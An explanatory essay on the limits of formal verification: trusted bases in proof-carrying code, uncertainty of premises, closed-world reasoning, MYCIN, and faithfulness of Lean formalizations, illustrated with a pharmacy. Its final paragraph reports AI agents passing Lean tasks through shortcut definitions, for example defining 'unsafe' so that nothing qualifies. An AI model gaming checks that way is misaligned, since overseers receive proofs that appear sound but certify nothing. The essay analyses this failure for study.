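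It is easy to assume, wrongly, that a method taken from one object can safely run on another object of the same declared type. *A Simple Typed Intermediate Language for Object-Oriented Languages* (Chen and Tarditi, 2005) gives an example with a class Point and a subclass Point2D, which adds a second coordinate, y. Each class has its own method for calculating a distance. A program takes the method from an object declared as a Point and runs it on another Point. If the first object is actually a Point2D, its method tries to read a y that the second object doesn't have.

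The false rule would hold in a language without subclasses, because an object's declared class would always be its actual class. A rule like this need not contradict the others, so a satisfiability check could easily miss it.

### Turning rules into lemmas

Appel's group at Princeton responded by proving the typing rules instead of assuming them, an approach called foundational proof-carrying code. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) explains the approach with a toy language in which a program is safe if its result is even. One typing rule is that an odd number plus an odd number is even. If the rules were axioms, someone could mistakenly add the rule that an even number plus an odd number is even, and the checker would then certify the program 4 + 3 as safe.

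Wu and colleagues instead define an even number as 2n and an odd number as 2n + 1, where n is an integer. The correct rule now has a proof, since (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1). The mistaken rule has none, because 2m + (2n + 1) is always odd. The real system, which handles machine code for Sparc processors, likewise defines each type by what is in memory and proves each typing rule from a description of what the instructions do.

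Wu and colleagues compare the lines of code and axioms that a user has to trust in the two designs:

| Trusted part | Necula's checker, used with SpecialJ | Foundational checker |
|---|---|---|
| Program that works out the statement to prove | 23,000 | — |
| Proof checker | 1,400 | 803 |
| Interpreter for the typing rules | 800 | — |
| Typing rules as axioms | 700 | — |
| Axioms and definitions of logic | — | 135 |
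| Axioms and definitions of arithmetic | — | 160 |
| Encoding of Sparc instructions | — | 460 |
| Effects of Sparc instructions | — | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | — | 105 |
| Total | about 26,000 | 2,668 |

Appel and colleagues give 36,000 lines for SpecialJ, but their count includes the runtime. Most of the saving comes from getting rid of the 23,000-line program that worked out what to prove, and has little to do with the false rule. The group could drop that program because its proofs are stated directly in terms of the machine code. The typing rules took up only 700 lines, but one false rule among them was enough to defeat the system. Appel and colleagues call the number of lines a crude measure.

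A user of the foundational checker still has to assume that its 803 lines of C are correct and that the compiler translates them correctly, although the compiled code is only about 3,900 instructions long and a patient person could read it. The user also has to trust the operating system to read the proof and to stop the program if the proof fails.

The largest assumption is the 1,465-line description of the Sparc processor. If it gives the wrong effect for an instruction, the proofs are about a processor that differs from the real one. Appel and colleagues described only part of the instruction set, but they made every instruction they left out illegal. A gap in their description therefore leads to the rejection of a safe program, whereas a gap in the pharmacy's interaction list leads to an unsafe sale.

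The definition of safety also has to be right. It requires that the program never execute an illegal instruction or access memory outside its permitted range. A mistake in this definition, or in any other used to state the theorem, would produce a proof of the wrong theorem. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't carry this risk, because the checker verifies every step that uses them. The typing rules rest on about 100,000 lines of such definitions and lemmas, none of which the user has to trust.

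In the first version, a proof could be a thousand times as large as the program it was about. Wu and colleagues avoided this by sending the proved rules to the checker once and then only a short hint with each program, which added 366 lines to the trusted base. *A Gradual Approach to a More Trustworthy, Yet Scalable, Proof-Carrying Code* (2002), from Necula's group, also sets out to prove the rules and remove them from the trusted base. In *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators*, Necula and Schneck (2003) propose a design in which the user has to trust only a small part of the program that examines the code.

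A pharmacy could not use this method as successfully. The Sparc's designers wrote down what each instruction should do, so the typing rules can be proved from a fairly short and stable description. Proving a rule about ibuprofen and warfarin would require premises about blood clotting and the stomach lining, and those might well be more doubtful than the rule itself.

### How doubt adds up

The author of a domain model can seldom be certain of a premise. Define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. A theorem named after the philosopher Ernest Adams says:

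The uncertainty of the conclusion of a valid inference is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

If the conclusion of a valid inference is false, at least one premise must be false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false, which is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false.

Forty premises that are each 99 percent certain together give rather weak support to the conclusion of a valid proof. Each premise has a 0.01 probability of being false, and these probabilities add up to 0.40, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.60. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.669. If each premise instead has a probability of 0.999, the lower bound is 0.96, and the probability that all are true, assuming independence, is about 0.961.

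Both figures are lower bounds. The conclusion may be more probable, since it can be true even when a premise is false. Its probability is as low as 0.60 only if no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. If errors tend to occur together, the premises are more likely to all be true. For example, if all 40 came from a single reference work that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, they would all be true with probability 0.99.

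Leaving aside bugs in the kernel, a longer proof is no less certain, because valid steps add no uncertainty and a premise counts only once however often the proof uses it. If a proof has a million steps and only two premises, each with a 0.999 probability of being true, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.998.

If "may dispense" means "is safe to dispense", the pharmacy's general rule is false because it has exceptions. Its uncertainty is then 1, and Adams's theorem puts no useful limit on the uncertainty of any conclusion drawn from it. But a proof about one sale needs the rule to hold only for one patient and one drug, and for most patients that narrower statement is very probable. People should therefore estimate the uncertainty of the narrower statement.

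Adams's theorem also helps with the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, but together they are contradictory. If belief requires only a high probability, she can reasonably hold them all. In a book of 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.999, the probability that all are true is only about 0.37.

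A pharmacist who maintains a list of 1,000 interactions may believe each entry and also believe that at least one is wrong. But if she added "at least one entry on this list is wrong" to the premises, they would contradict one another, and the kernel would accept a proof of anything. The kernel treats every premise as true, so she has to keep track of her doubts outside the proof. She can still be much more confident in a conclusion that depends on three entries than in the list as a whole.

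### When doubt about the model outweighs the proved risk

Suppose the pharmacy buys a dispensing machine with three scanners. Each scanner misreads one label in a thousand, and the machine hands out the wrong drug only if all three misread the same label. If their errors are independent, this happens once in a billion packages. A kernel can check that calculation, but the pharmacy then knows only what the probability of a wrong drug is if these assumptions about the scanners are right.

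Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, take the possibility of a flawed argument into account with a standard formula from probability theory:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

X is the failure, and A means that the argument about it has no flaw. P(X | A), the probability of X given A, is the only part that the argument itself can supply.

For the dispensing machine, P(X | A) is 10⁻⁹. Say there is a chance of one in a thousand that the model is wrong, perhaps because a new supplier's labels confuse all three scanners. Say also that in this case the machine hands out the wrong drug once in a hundred packages. Then:

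P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total rate is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the proved rate, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the model. Under the same assumptions, a fourth scanner would lower the proved rate to one in a trillion but leave the total at about 10⁻⁵. The pharmacy could halve the total by halving the chance that the model is wrong.

Ord and colleagues use slightly different numbers in an example where a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion and both unknown quantities are one in a thousand. The resulting probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same reasoning to elections. If a statistical model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, most of the remaining doubt is about the model.

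The probability that an argument is flawed is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues start from retractions of scientific papers. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database were retracted, but one statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies of hospitals, where about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong even though lives depend on them. These figures don't measure how often people get a formal model wrong. But the conclusion doesn't need precise numbers, because almost any realistic estimate is far higher than one in a billion.

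When a report puts a risk close to zero, doubt about its argument almost always raises the estimate, because there is hardly any room below it. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report says. For a risk of 10 percent, the correction would be negligible.

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) challenges such figures with a point made by Ord and colleagues, that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the probability it gives.

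Many machine-checked proofs go further and conclude that a failure is impossible. P(X | A) is then zero, but there can still be a real risk because the second half of the formula remains. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those in the background theory, the model and the calculations. A kernel helps mainly with the calculations. If theory, model and calculations each had an independent 0.999 probability of being right, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.003. Perfect calculations would reduce it to about 0.002.

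A second argument can reduce the doubt further if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A trial with real packages would provide such an argument for the dispensing machine, because it doesn't assume that the scanners' errors are independent. A second proof from the same model would add very little, because it would rest on that same assumption.

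### The list of premises

A certificate records each premise at the step that uses it, so a simple program can list exactly which premises a conclusion used. Lean's list of axioms serves the same purpose, and it revealed the false axiom behind the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The list doesn't include conditions in the theorem's own statement, so a reviewer also has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

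For the sale of ibuprofen, the list would be:

- the rule for dispensing, applied to this patient and ibuprofen
- the patient has a valid prescription for ibuprofen
- the patient's record shows no allergy to ibuprofen
- warfarin is the only drug the patient takes
- the interaction list does not pair warfarin with ibuprofen

The full domain model might have tens of thousands of entries, which nobody could review before a sale. A pharmacist can read these five lines in a few seconds and would probably stop at the last one. The program has to write out the premises it gets from missing entries, because a list of only the existing entries would leave out the dangerous premise.

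The list of premises a proof cites can also reveal a contradiction. The proof that the pharmacy may dispense penicillin to the patient on warfarin cites a twelve-year-old's age and a prescription for aspirin. Neither is relevant to that patient, and a reviewer who noticed them would soon find the two rules that contradict each other.

Adams's theorem can help reviewers decide which premises to check first. Suppose 39 of a proof's premises each have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.9. The uncertainties add up to 0.139, and 0.1 of this comes from the one doubtful premise. If research raised that premise's probability to 0.999, the lower bound on the conclusion's probability would rise from 0.861 to 0.96, whereas complete certainty about the other 39 would raise it only to 0.9. The pharmacy could also count how many sales depend on each premise and start with the doubtful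 premises that affect the most sales.

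## When rules are missing

A reviewer can question every premise that a proof cites, but a missing rule doesn't appear in the proof. If the pharmacy's domain model has no rule about stomach ulcers, a proof that a sale of ibuprofen is allowed will not mention ulcers, and the reviewer has to think of them unaided. Programs can find some gaps in a set of rules but not this one, although people would call the rules incomplete in either case.

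### Three meanings of "complete"

Logicians call a logic complete if its rules of inference are strong enough to derive everything that follows from any set of premises. This is the converse of the soundness theorem:

If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic, which deals with "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some", is complete in this sense. (His better-known incompleteness theorems concern theories such as arithmetic, in which some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.) So if the pharmacy's rules and records imply something, a proof of it exists, but this doesn't help if the rules leave out something important.

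People also call a rule set complete if it gives a verdict in every case its vocabulary can express. We call such a rule set case-complete. The pharmacy's original rule is not case-complete, because it states when the pharmacy may dispense a drug and leaves all other cases open.

In everyday speech, a rule set is complete if it covers everything that matters. A machine can check case-completeness from the rules alone, but someone has to compare the rules with the world to judge their coverage, including the parts of the world the rules have no words for.

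### A check of 1,024 cases

Suppose the pharmacy replaces its rule with a table that uses ten yes/no attributes. One is whether the patient has a valid prescription. The other nine are warnings: a recorded allergy to the drug, a listed interaction, age under 16, pregnancy, breastfeeding, kidney disease, liver disease, heart failure and asthma. Ten attributes with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and three rules deal with all of them:

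| Condition | Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No valid prescription | Refuse | 512 |
| Valid prescription and at least one warning | Refer to the pharmacist | 511 |
| Valid prescription and no warnings | Dispense | 1 |

A program can go through the 1,024 cases and confirm that each has exactly one verdict. With 40 attributes there would be over a trillion cases, so the pharmacy would use a solver instead. The solver looks for a case that meets none of the conditions, and for a case that meets two conditions with different verdicts. If it proves that neither exists, the table gives every case exactly one verdict.

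This check catches real mistakes. Suppose the author forgot asthma when writing the rule for referrals but remembered it in the rule for dispensing. A patient with a valid prescription, asthma and no other warning would meet none of the conditions, and the program would report that case. The author could prevent all such reports by adding a final rule, "otherwise, dispense", but that rule would decide cases that nobody had considered. "Otherwise, refer to the pharmacist" would also pass the check and is much safer. Appel's group made a similar choice when they treated as illegal every processor instruction they had not described.

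Now suppose a patient once had a bleeding stomach ulcer. Ibuprofen could make it bleed again, but the table has no attribute for ulcers. The patient has a valid prescription and none of the nine warnings, so the verdict is "dispense". The check still passes, because it covers only cases described by the ten attributes.

No change to the three rules can repair this. Adding ulcers as an eleventh attribute would give 2,048 cases, two for each of the old ones. If two patients have a prescription and no other warning, but one has an ulcer, the right verdict is "refer" for that patient and "dispense" for the other. Any table that uses only the ten attributes has to treat both patients alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

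Adding an attribute for ulcers to the vocabulary is not enough, because somebody also has to know that ulcers matter and write a rule about them. If the author adds the attribute but leaves the rules as they are, the table contains 1,024 refusals, 1,022 referrals and 2 verdicts of "dispense". These add up to 2,048, and the check passes again.

### Treating a missing entry as a "no"

Facts can be missing too, and a program needs some policy for that. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, compares two. Under the open-world assumption, a program accepts only what it can prove from the database. Under the closed-world assumption, it also assumes that a simple positive statement is false whenever the database does not imply it:

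If DB ⊬ P(c), then add ¬P(c).

In Reiter's example, an airline's database has no entry for a flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so people conclude that the flight does not make that connection. In another example, a database covers four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. It records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the open-world assumption, no teacher can be proved not to teach B, because the database contains no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d do not teach B, which is what most people would expect.

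The alternative is to write down every negative fact. Of the 12 teacher-student pairs here, 4 are positive, so someone would have to enter the other 8. In a realistic database, the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. Without some assumption of completeness, many ordinary conclusions can't be proved. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out that a list of enrolments never implies that a course is empty, because an unlisted student might have enrolled. The pharmacy's proof has the same problem with the premise that warfarin is the only drug the patient takes.

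Reiter says that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain, and he thinks most applications justify this. The assumption is reasonable for an airline, which decides what flights it operates. But warfarin and ibuprofen interact whether or not anyone lists them. If the pharmacy's rule requires that a drug not interact with anything the patient takes, and this interaction isn't listed, the program finds no proof that the two drugs interact and concludes that they don't.

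Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, analyses the way programs usually do this. A program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. (If the search for a proof never ends, the program gets no answer.) Clark showed that this rule yields only negative facts that follow from a "completed" database, in which each list of sufficient conditions becomes a full definition. For warfarin, the completed list begins like this:

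Interacts(warfarin, y) ↔ y = aspirin ∨ y = amiodarone ∨ …

Here ∨ means "or" and the double arrow means "if and only if". The author wrote only the "if" half, that warfarin interacts with each of these drugs. Kowalski observes in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* that negation as failure adds the "only if" half whether or not the author intended it.

The completed list also relies on names. To conclude that ibuprofen is not on it, the program needs the premise that ibuprofen is not aspirin. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, lists two assumptions that go with the closed world: that different names refer to different things, and that the database mentions everything that exists. Both can fail in a pharmacy. Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, so a program that treated the two names as different drugs would miss an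 interaction listed under "ibuprofen". Patients also take herbal remedies that the pharmacy has never stocked.

The closed-world assumption can even introduce a contradiction. Suppose a patient got a rash after taking two new drugs, and nobody knows which one caused it, so her record lists an allergy to "penicillin or codeine". The record implies neither allergy individually, so the program assumes that she has neither, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which cannot express sentences like "A or B". The pharmacy could avoid the problem by recording both allergies until she has been tested.

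### Conclusions that new information can withdraw

In ordinary deduction, an extra premise never removes a conclusion:

If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ together with ψ ⊢ φ, for any ψ.

A proof of φ from Γ remains valid when a new premise ψ is added, because the proof uses only premises in Γ and all of them are still available. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic.

Reasoning under the closed-world assumption is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Suppose a pharmacist adds the line "warfarin – ibuprofen" to the interaction list. The program can now prove that the drugs interact, so it can no longer infer that they don't, or derive permission to sell ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin.

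The non-monotonic step takes place before the kernel starts, so it doesn't conflict with the way kernels like Lean's check ordinary deductions. A program turns the list into premises, including one that the listed drugs, and no others, interact with warfarin. After the pharmacist changes the list, the program replaces that premise. The old proof is still valid, and the kernel would accept it again from the old premise. A certificate for a sale should therefore record which version of the list it used, and the pharmacy should not reuse yesterday's proof.

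A more cautious program would return a third verdict, "unknown", when it can prove neither that two drugs interact nor that they don't. In those cases, it would refuse the sale or refer it to a pharmacist. With the original list, this would have protected the patient on warfarin.

The trouble is the number of unknowns, since a pharmacy with 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs. At one pair a minute, a pharmacist working 40 hours a week would need about four years to review them all, and many would still be unknown because nobody has studied them. In the meantime, the program would refer almost every patient who takes two drugs, and busy staff might start approving the referrals without reading them.

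As a compromise, Kowalski suggests that a program may use negation as failure for a concept only if someone has explicitly declared the list of cases complete. The pharmacy could do this for a few old, well-studied drugs and leave the rest open. If someone declared the list for warfarin complete without noticing that ibuprofen was missing, the declaration would be false and the program would still permit the sale. But the premises would now include the claim that the list contains every drug that interacts with warfarin. A reviewer could question that claim more easily than a missing entry, and someone would be responsible for it.

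### Exceptions that no one can list

The computer scientist John McCarthy called a more general difficulty the qualification problem. He recalls in *Circumscription* that it arose as soon as he tried to write everyday knowledge in logic. One example is the rule that you can use a rowboat to cross a river. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Each condition you add makes the rule harder to apply, and anyone can still think of another that you have left out.

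The pharmacy's rule has the same problem. It assumes that nobody forged the prescription, that the manufacturer has not recalled the tablets, and that the patient has not bought aspirin at a supermarket on the way. The author could add a condition for each of these, but the program would then need premises, for every sale, that none of these things had happened. If she adds every condition she can think of, she may end up with a rule that no pharmacy can use.

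The frame problem is similar but concerns change. To represent an action in logic, it seems we have to state both what it changes and everything it leaves unchanged. A sale of ibuprofen adds an entry to the patient's record and doesn't alter the patient's age or the stock of penicillin, but a rule that mentions only the new entry doesn't imply that the age and the stock stay the same. A model with 50 actions and 200 facts might need close to 10,000 statements that a certain action does not affect a certain fact.

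The usual solution is to assume by default that facts stay the same unless a rule specifies that an action changes them. Researchers took many years to make this precise, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now "more-or-less solved". (Philosophers discuss a broader version, about how anyone decides which of their beliefs an event affects.) Whoever writes the rules must still list the effects that actions do have. If they leave out that ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining, a patient with a healthy stomach will still have one in the model after taking the drug.

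### Defaults, circumscription and priorities

Logicians have developed several ways to reason with rules that have exceptions. In default logic, another of Reiter's inventions, a rule can include a consistency condition. For example, a rule can allow the conclusion that a sale is safe if the patient has a valid prescription and nothing known contradicts that conclusion. If someone later enters a reason why the sale is unsafe, the default no longer applies, so the author doesn't have to rewrite the rule for each new exception.

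Default logic also works well for the twelve-year-old whose aspirin prescription made the pharmacy's rules contradictory. If both rules are defaults, applying one blocks the other. This gives two sets of conclusions, each internally consistent, one permitting the aspirin and the other forbidding it. A cautious program would accept only the conclusions found in both sets, so it would reach no conclusion about whether the aspirin is allowed.

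Circumscription, McCarthy's own proposal, reaches similar results by a different method. The author commonly adds one condition, "the case is not abnormal", to the rule for dispensing, and states separately what makes a case abnormal, such as aspirin for a child. The program uses only those interpretations that make the premises true and have no more abnormal cases than the premises require. A sale therefore counts as normal unless the premises require it to be abnormal.

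McCarthy calls conclusions from circumscription "conjectures" that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. He adds that a program might act on such a conclusion at once, or more cautiously look for further facts first. Neither method protects the patient on warfarin. The domain model doesn't include the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, so it is consistent to assume that the sale is safe, and nothing forces the sale to be abnormal.

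When two rules conflict, the author can also rank them. If the rule about children outranks the general rule, the program refuses the aspirin. Allowing aspirin that a specialist has prescribed would then require a rule that ranks higher still. The ranking adds information that the rules don't contain, so the author has to get it from another source.

Laws often indicate which of two conflicting rules gives way. Kowalski discusses a section of the British Nationality Act 1981 under which the Secretary of State may deprive people of citizenship in certain circumstances. A later subsection says that he shall not do so unless he is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for the person to remain a citizen. A program that encoded both as ordinary rules could derive both that he may deprive someone of citizenship and that he may not. But the provision granting the power begins with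 the words "subject to the provisions of this section", which show that the power gives way to the restriction. Kowalski therefore removes the contradiction by adding a condition to the power, that the Secretary of State is satisfied as the later subsection requires.

He also shows how easy it is to get this wrong. Suppose a programmer writes the restriction as "if the Secretary of State deprives someone of citizenship, then he is satisfied about the public good". The program would then infer that he was satisfied whenever he deprived someone of citizenship, so the restriction would no longer restrict him.

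With any of these methods, an author can write a general rule now and add exceptions later. This improves on ordinary rules, but people still have to supply the exceptions.

### MYCIN

A set of rules can be useful without covering every case. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, used rules based on specialists' judgement to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors in a blinded study.

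A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment for each case based on the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment that each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the treatments without knowing who had recommended them or that a computer was involved.

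| Source of the treatment | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority | Cases where it missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
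| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, but the best specialist received 50. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four would have prescribed only penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. The ten cases show that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task, but not that it was better.

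Yu and colleagues give one reason for the good result: doctors have to think of a disease before they can recognize it, whereas a rare disease remained available to MYCIN once someone had entered it. Five of the seven missed infections in the study involved one patient with tuberculous meningitis, and a subtle clue was that the symptoms had begun a week before the patient came to hospital. MYCIN checked for such clues systematically. A rule set can therefore be more thorough than a person about the factors it includes.

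The study deliberately included only patients with meningitis, so it could not show what MYCIN would do outside its field. McCarthy (1984) gives an example in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were over, because the diarrhoea needs treatment too. MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death.

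MYCIN dealt better with bacteria it had no information about. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user entered the new bacterium, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". This gap did little harm because the user could see it, whereas the advice on cholera looked ordinary. McCarthy thought that most doctors would know to look elsewhere for the rest of the cholera treatment, and that MYCIN did reasonably well if its users had common sense and understood its limits. Some of the experts he asked would have allowed it to be sold if someone kept the rules up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near ready because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

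### The British Nationality Act as a program

Legislation seems better suited to formal rules than medicine, because its rules are already written down. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an attempt to translate the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on Horn clauses. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without help from a legal expert. The complete program would have about 500 rules. Under one of the first, roughly, a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force to a parent who was a citizen or settled there.

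Later sections of the Act kept showing that earlier rules were inadequate. The rule about parents had left out children born after a parent's death. Illegitimate children could also become legitimate if their parents married, so the program had to record who was a parent of whom on what date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can rigorously derive theorems from axioms, they write, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

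The team could at least look for the missing rules in a text. Kowalski quotes the Act's closed-world declaration, a section under which nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen or British subject "otherwise than under this Act". Parliament can make a list of the routes to a legal status complete by declaring it complete, but a pharmacist cannot do this for a list of the drugs that interact with warfarin.

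Negation as failure still went wrong in one place. The Act says that a newborn infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If a programmer uses negation as failure throughout, a foundling whose parents are unknown gets the following result:

1. The program tries to prove that the infant had a qualifying parent. It fails, because nobody knows who the parents are.
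2. It concludes that the infant had no qualifying parent.
3. It treats this conclusion as showing the contrary, so the infant does not become a citizen.

This is the opposite of what the Act intends. The team solved the problem by accepting "no qualifying parent" only when both parents were known and neither qualified. While working on this rule, they found a gap in the Act. If someone later identified the parents and neither qualified, the child's citizenship would have to be withdrawn, but the Act made no provision for this.

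The Act does not define some of its terms, such as "good character". The program left the judgement to its users and gave qualified answers, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This makes the assumption explicit and keeps the logic simple, but it may leave users to decide the hard part of the case.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms in law always have unsettled edges, which he called their open texture. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Hart's view that such a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people can reasonably disagree about a bicycle or roller skates. Similarly, the pharmacy's rules leave it unclear whether a patient who rubs ibuprofen gel on a sore knee "takes"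 ibuprofen. A check for case-completeness can't reveal this uncertainty, because it treats every attribute as a yes or no that someone has already decided.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that even a rule's core cases could be in doubt. He imagined patriots who want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller concluded that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves. Even if that conclusion is too strong, his example shows a difficulty for a program. The program checks whether the truck is a vehicle, gets the correct answer "yes", and applies a rule whose author had not thought of memorials.

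## Translating intentions into formal statements

A formalization is called faithful if it means what its author intended. An author may think of every case that matters and still write an unfaithful one. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### A power of n

Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao run a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results in Lean. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an episode from this project in January 2026. One part of the project needed an inequality, which GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical text. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, proved the Lean version very quickly.

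The inequality contained the term n^(3/2). In Lean, the meaning of a division sign depends on the type of the numbers involved. If they are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean discards the remainder, so 7/2 is 3 and 3/2 is 1. The term therefore changed as follows:

- intended: n^(3/2) = n^1.5 = n√n
- in Lean: n^(3/2) = n^1 = n

For n = 10,000, the intended value is 1,000,000 but the Lean value is 10,000. AlphaProof produced a valid proof of a different inequality from the intended one.

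A contributor noticed that the statement used natural-number division in several places and submitted a correction. Tao approved the correction, which also removed AlphaProof's proof, and opened a new task for the inequality the project actually needed. He thinks the mistake was probably his own, because he had not reviewed Copilot's translation carefully enough. Lean had accepted the statement, and it "looked" right.

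Tao calls this a minor speed bump. He says a person might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove or oddly stated, whereas an AI tool may not. But someone would eventually have tried to use the inequality in another proof and found that it did not fit. Errors in intermediate results therefore tend to be found, provided that the final theorems are stated correctly. No later proof tests a final theorem, or the pharmacy's conclusion that it may dispense a drug, since the pharmacy's next step is to hand over the drug.

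### Ways to get a statement wrong

Suppose the pharmacy limits a drug to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and writes the rule as dose/weight ≤ 10. A dose of 219 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child exceeds the limit, at 10.95 milligrams per kilogram. But if the rule uses natural-number division, which drops the remainder, 219/20 is 10 and the dose passes.

Using real numbers would fix this but leave another problem, because Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0. If someone left the child's weight blank and the program stored it as 0, every dose would pass. Mejari and colleagues encountered the same convention when they proved that dividing a measurement y = φθ by φ recovers the unknown number θ. If φ is 0, Lean calculates 0/0 = 0, whatever θ is, so they had to add the hypothesis that φ is not 0. The convention did no harm there, because the claim is false without that hypothesis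 and can't be proved. But the pharmacy's rule is a premise, which the kernel accepts without proof. Writing the rule as dose ≤ 10 × weight avoids both problems.

People also leave out hypotheses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a contest problem with 997 points in a plane, in which the midpoint of every pair is coloured red. The task is to prove that at least 1,991 points are red. The first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the Lean statement was false.

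A missing hypothesis doesn't always matter. The Lean version of one linear algebra exercise omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The result holds for every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also criticize this omission, mistakenly saying that the result needs the condition.

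Contradictory hypotheses are worse than missing ones, because they make everything provable. Another contest problem is about an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that the sequence not repeat every N′ letters for any N′ less than N. The requirement covered N′ = 0, but every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0 letters. No sequence could meet the hypotheses, so the conclusion had a trivial proof.

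The order of "for every" and "there is" matters as well. "For every sale there is a pharmacist who checks it" lets the staff share the work, but "there is a pharmacist who checks every sale" requires one person to do all of it. The same swap can make a mathematical definition wrong. A function is continuous at a point if, for every tolerance ε, there is a distance δ within which the function's value changes by less than ε. If δ comes first, one distance has to work for all tolerances, and only functions that are constant near the point qualify.

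A bad definition can be the hardest fault to see. Suppose an AI agent has to prove that the pharmacy's program never releases an unsafe drug, and may define "unsafe" itself. If it chooses a definition that no drug meets, the theorem looks the same but has a one-line proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which a large group of AI agents worked together, and 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

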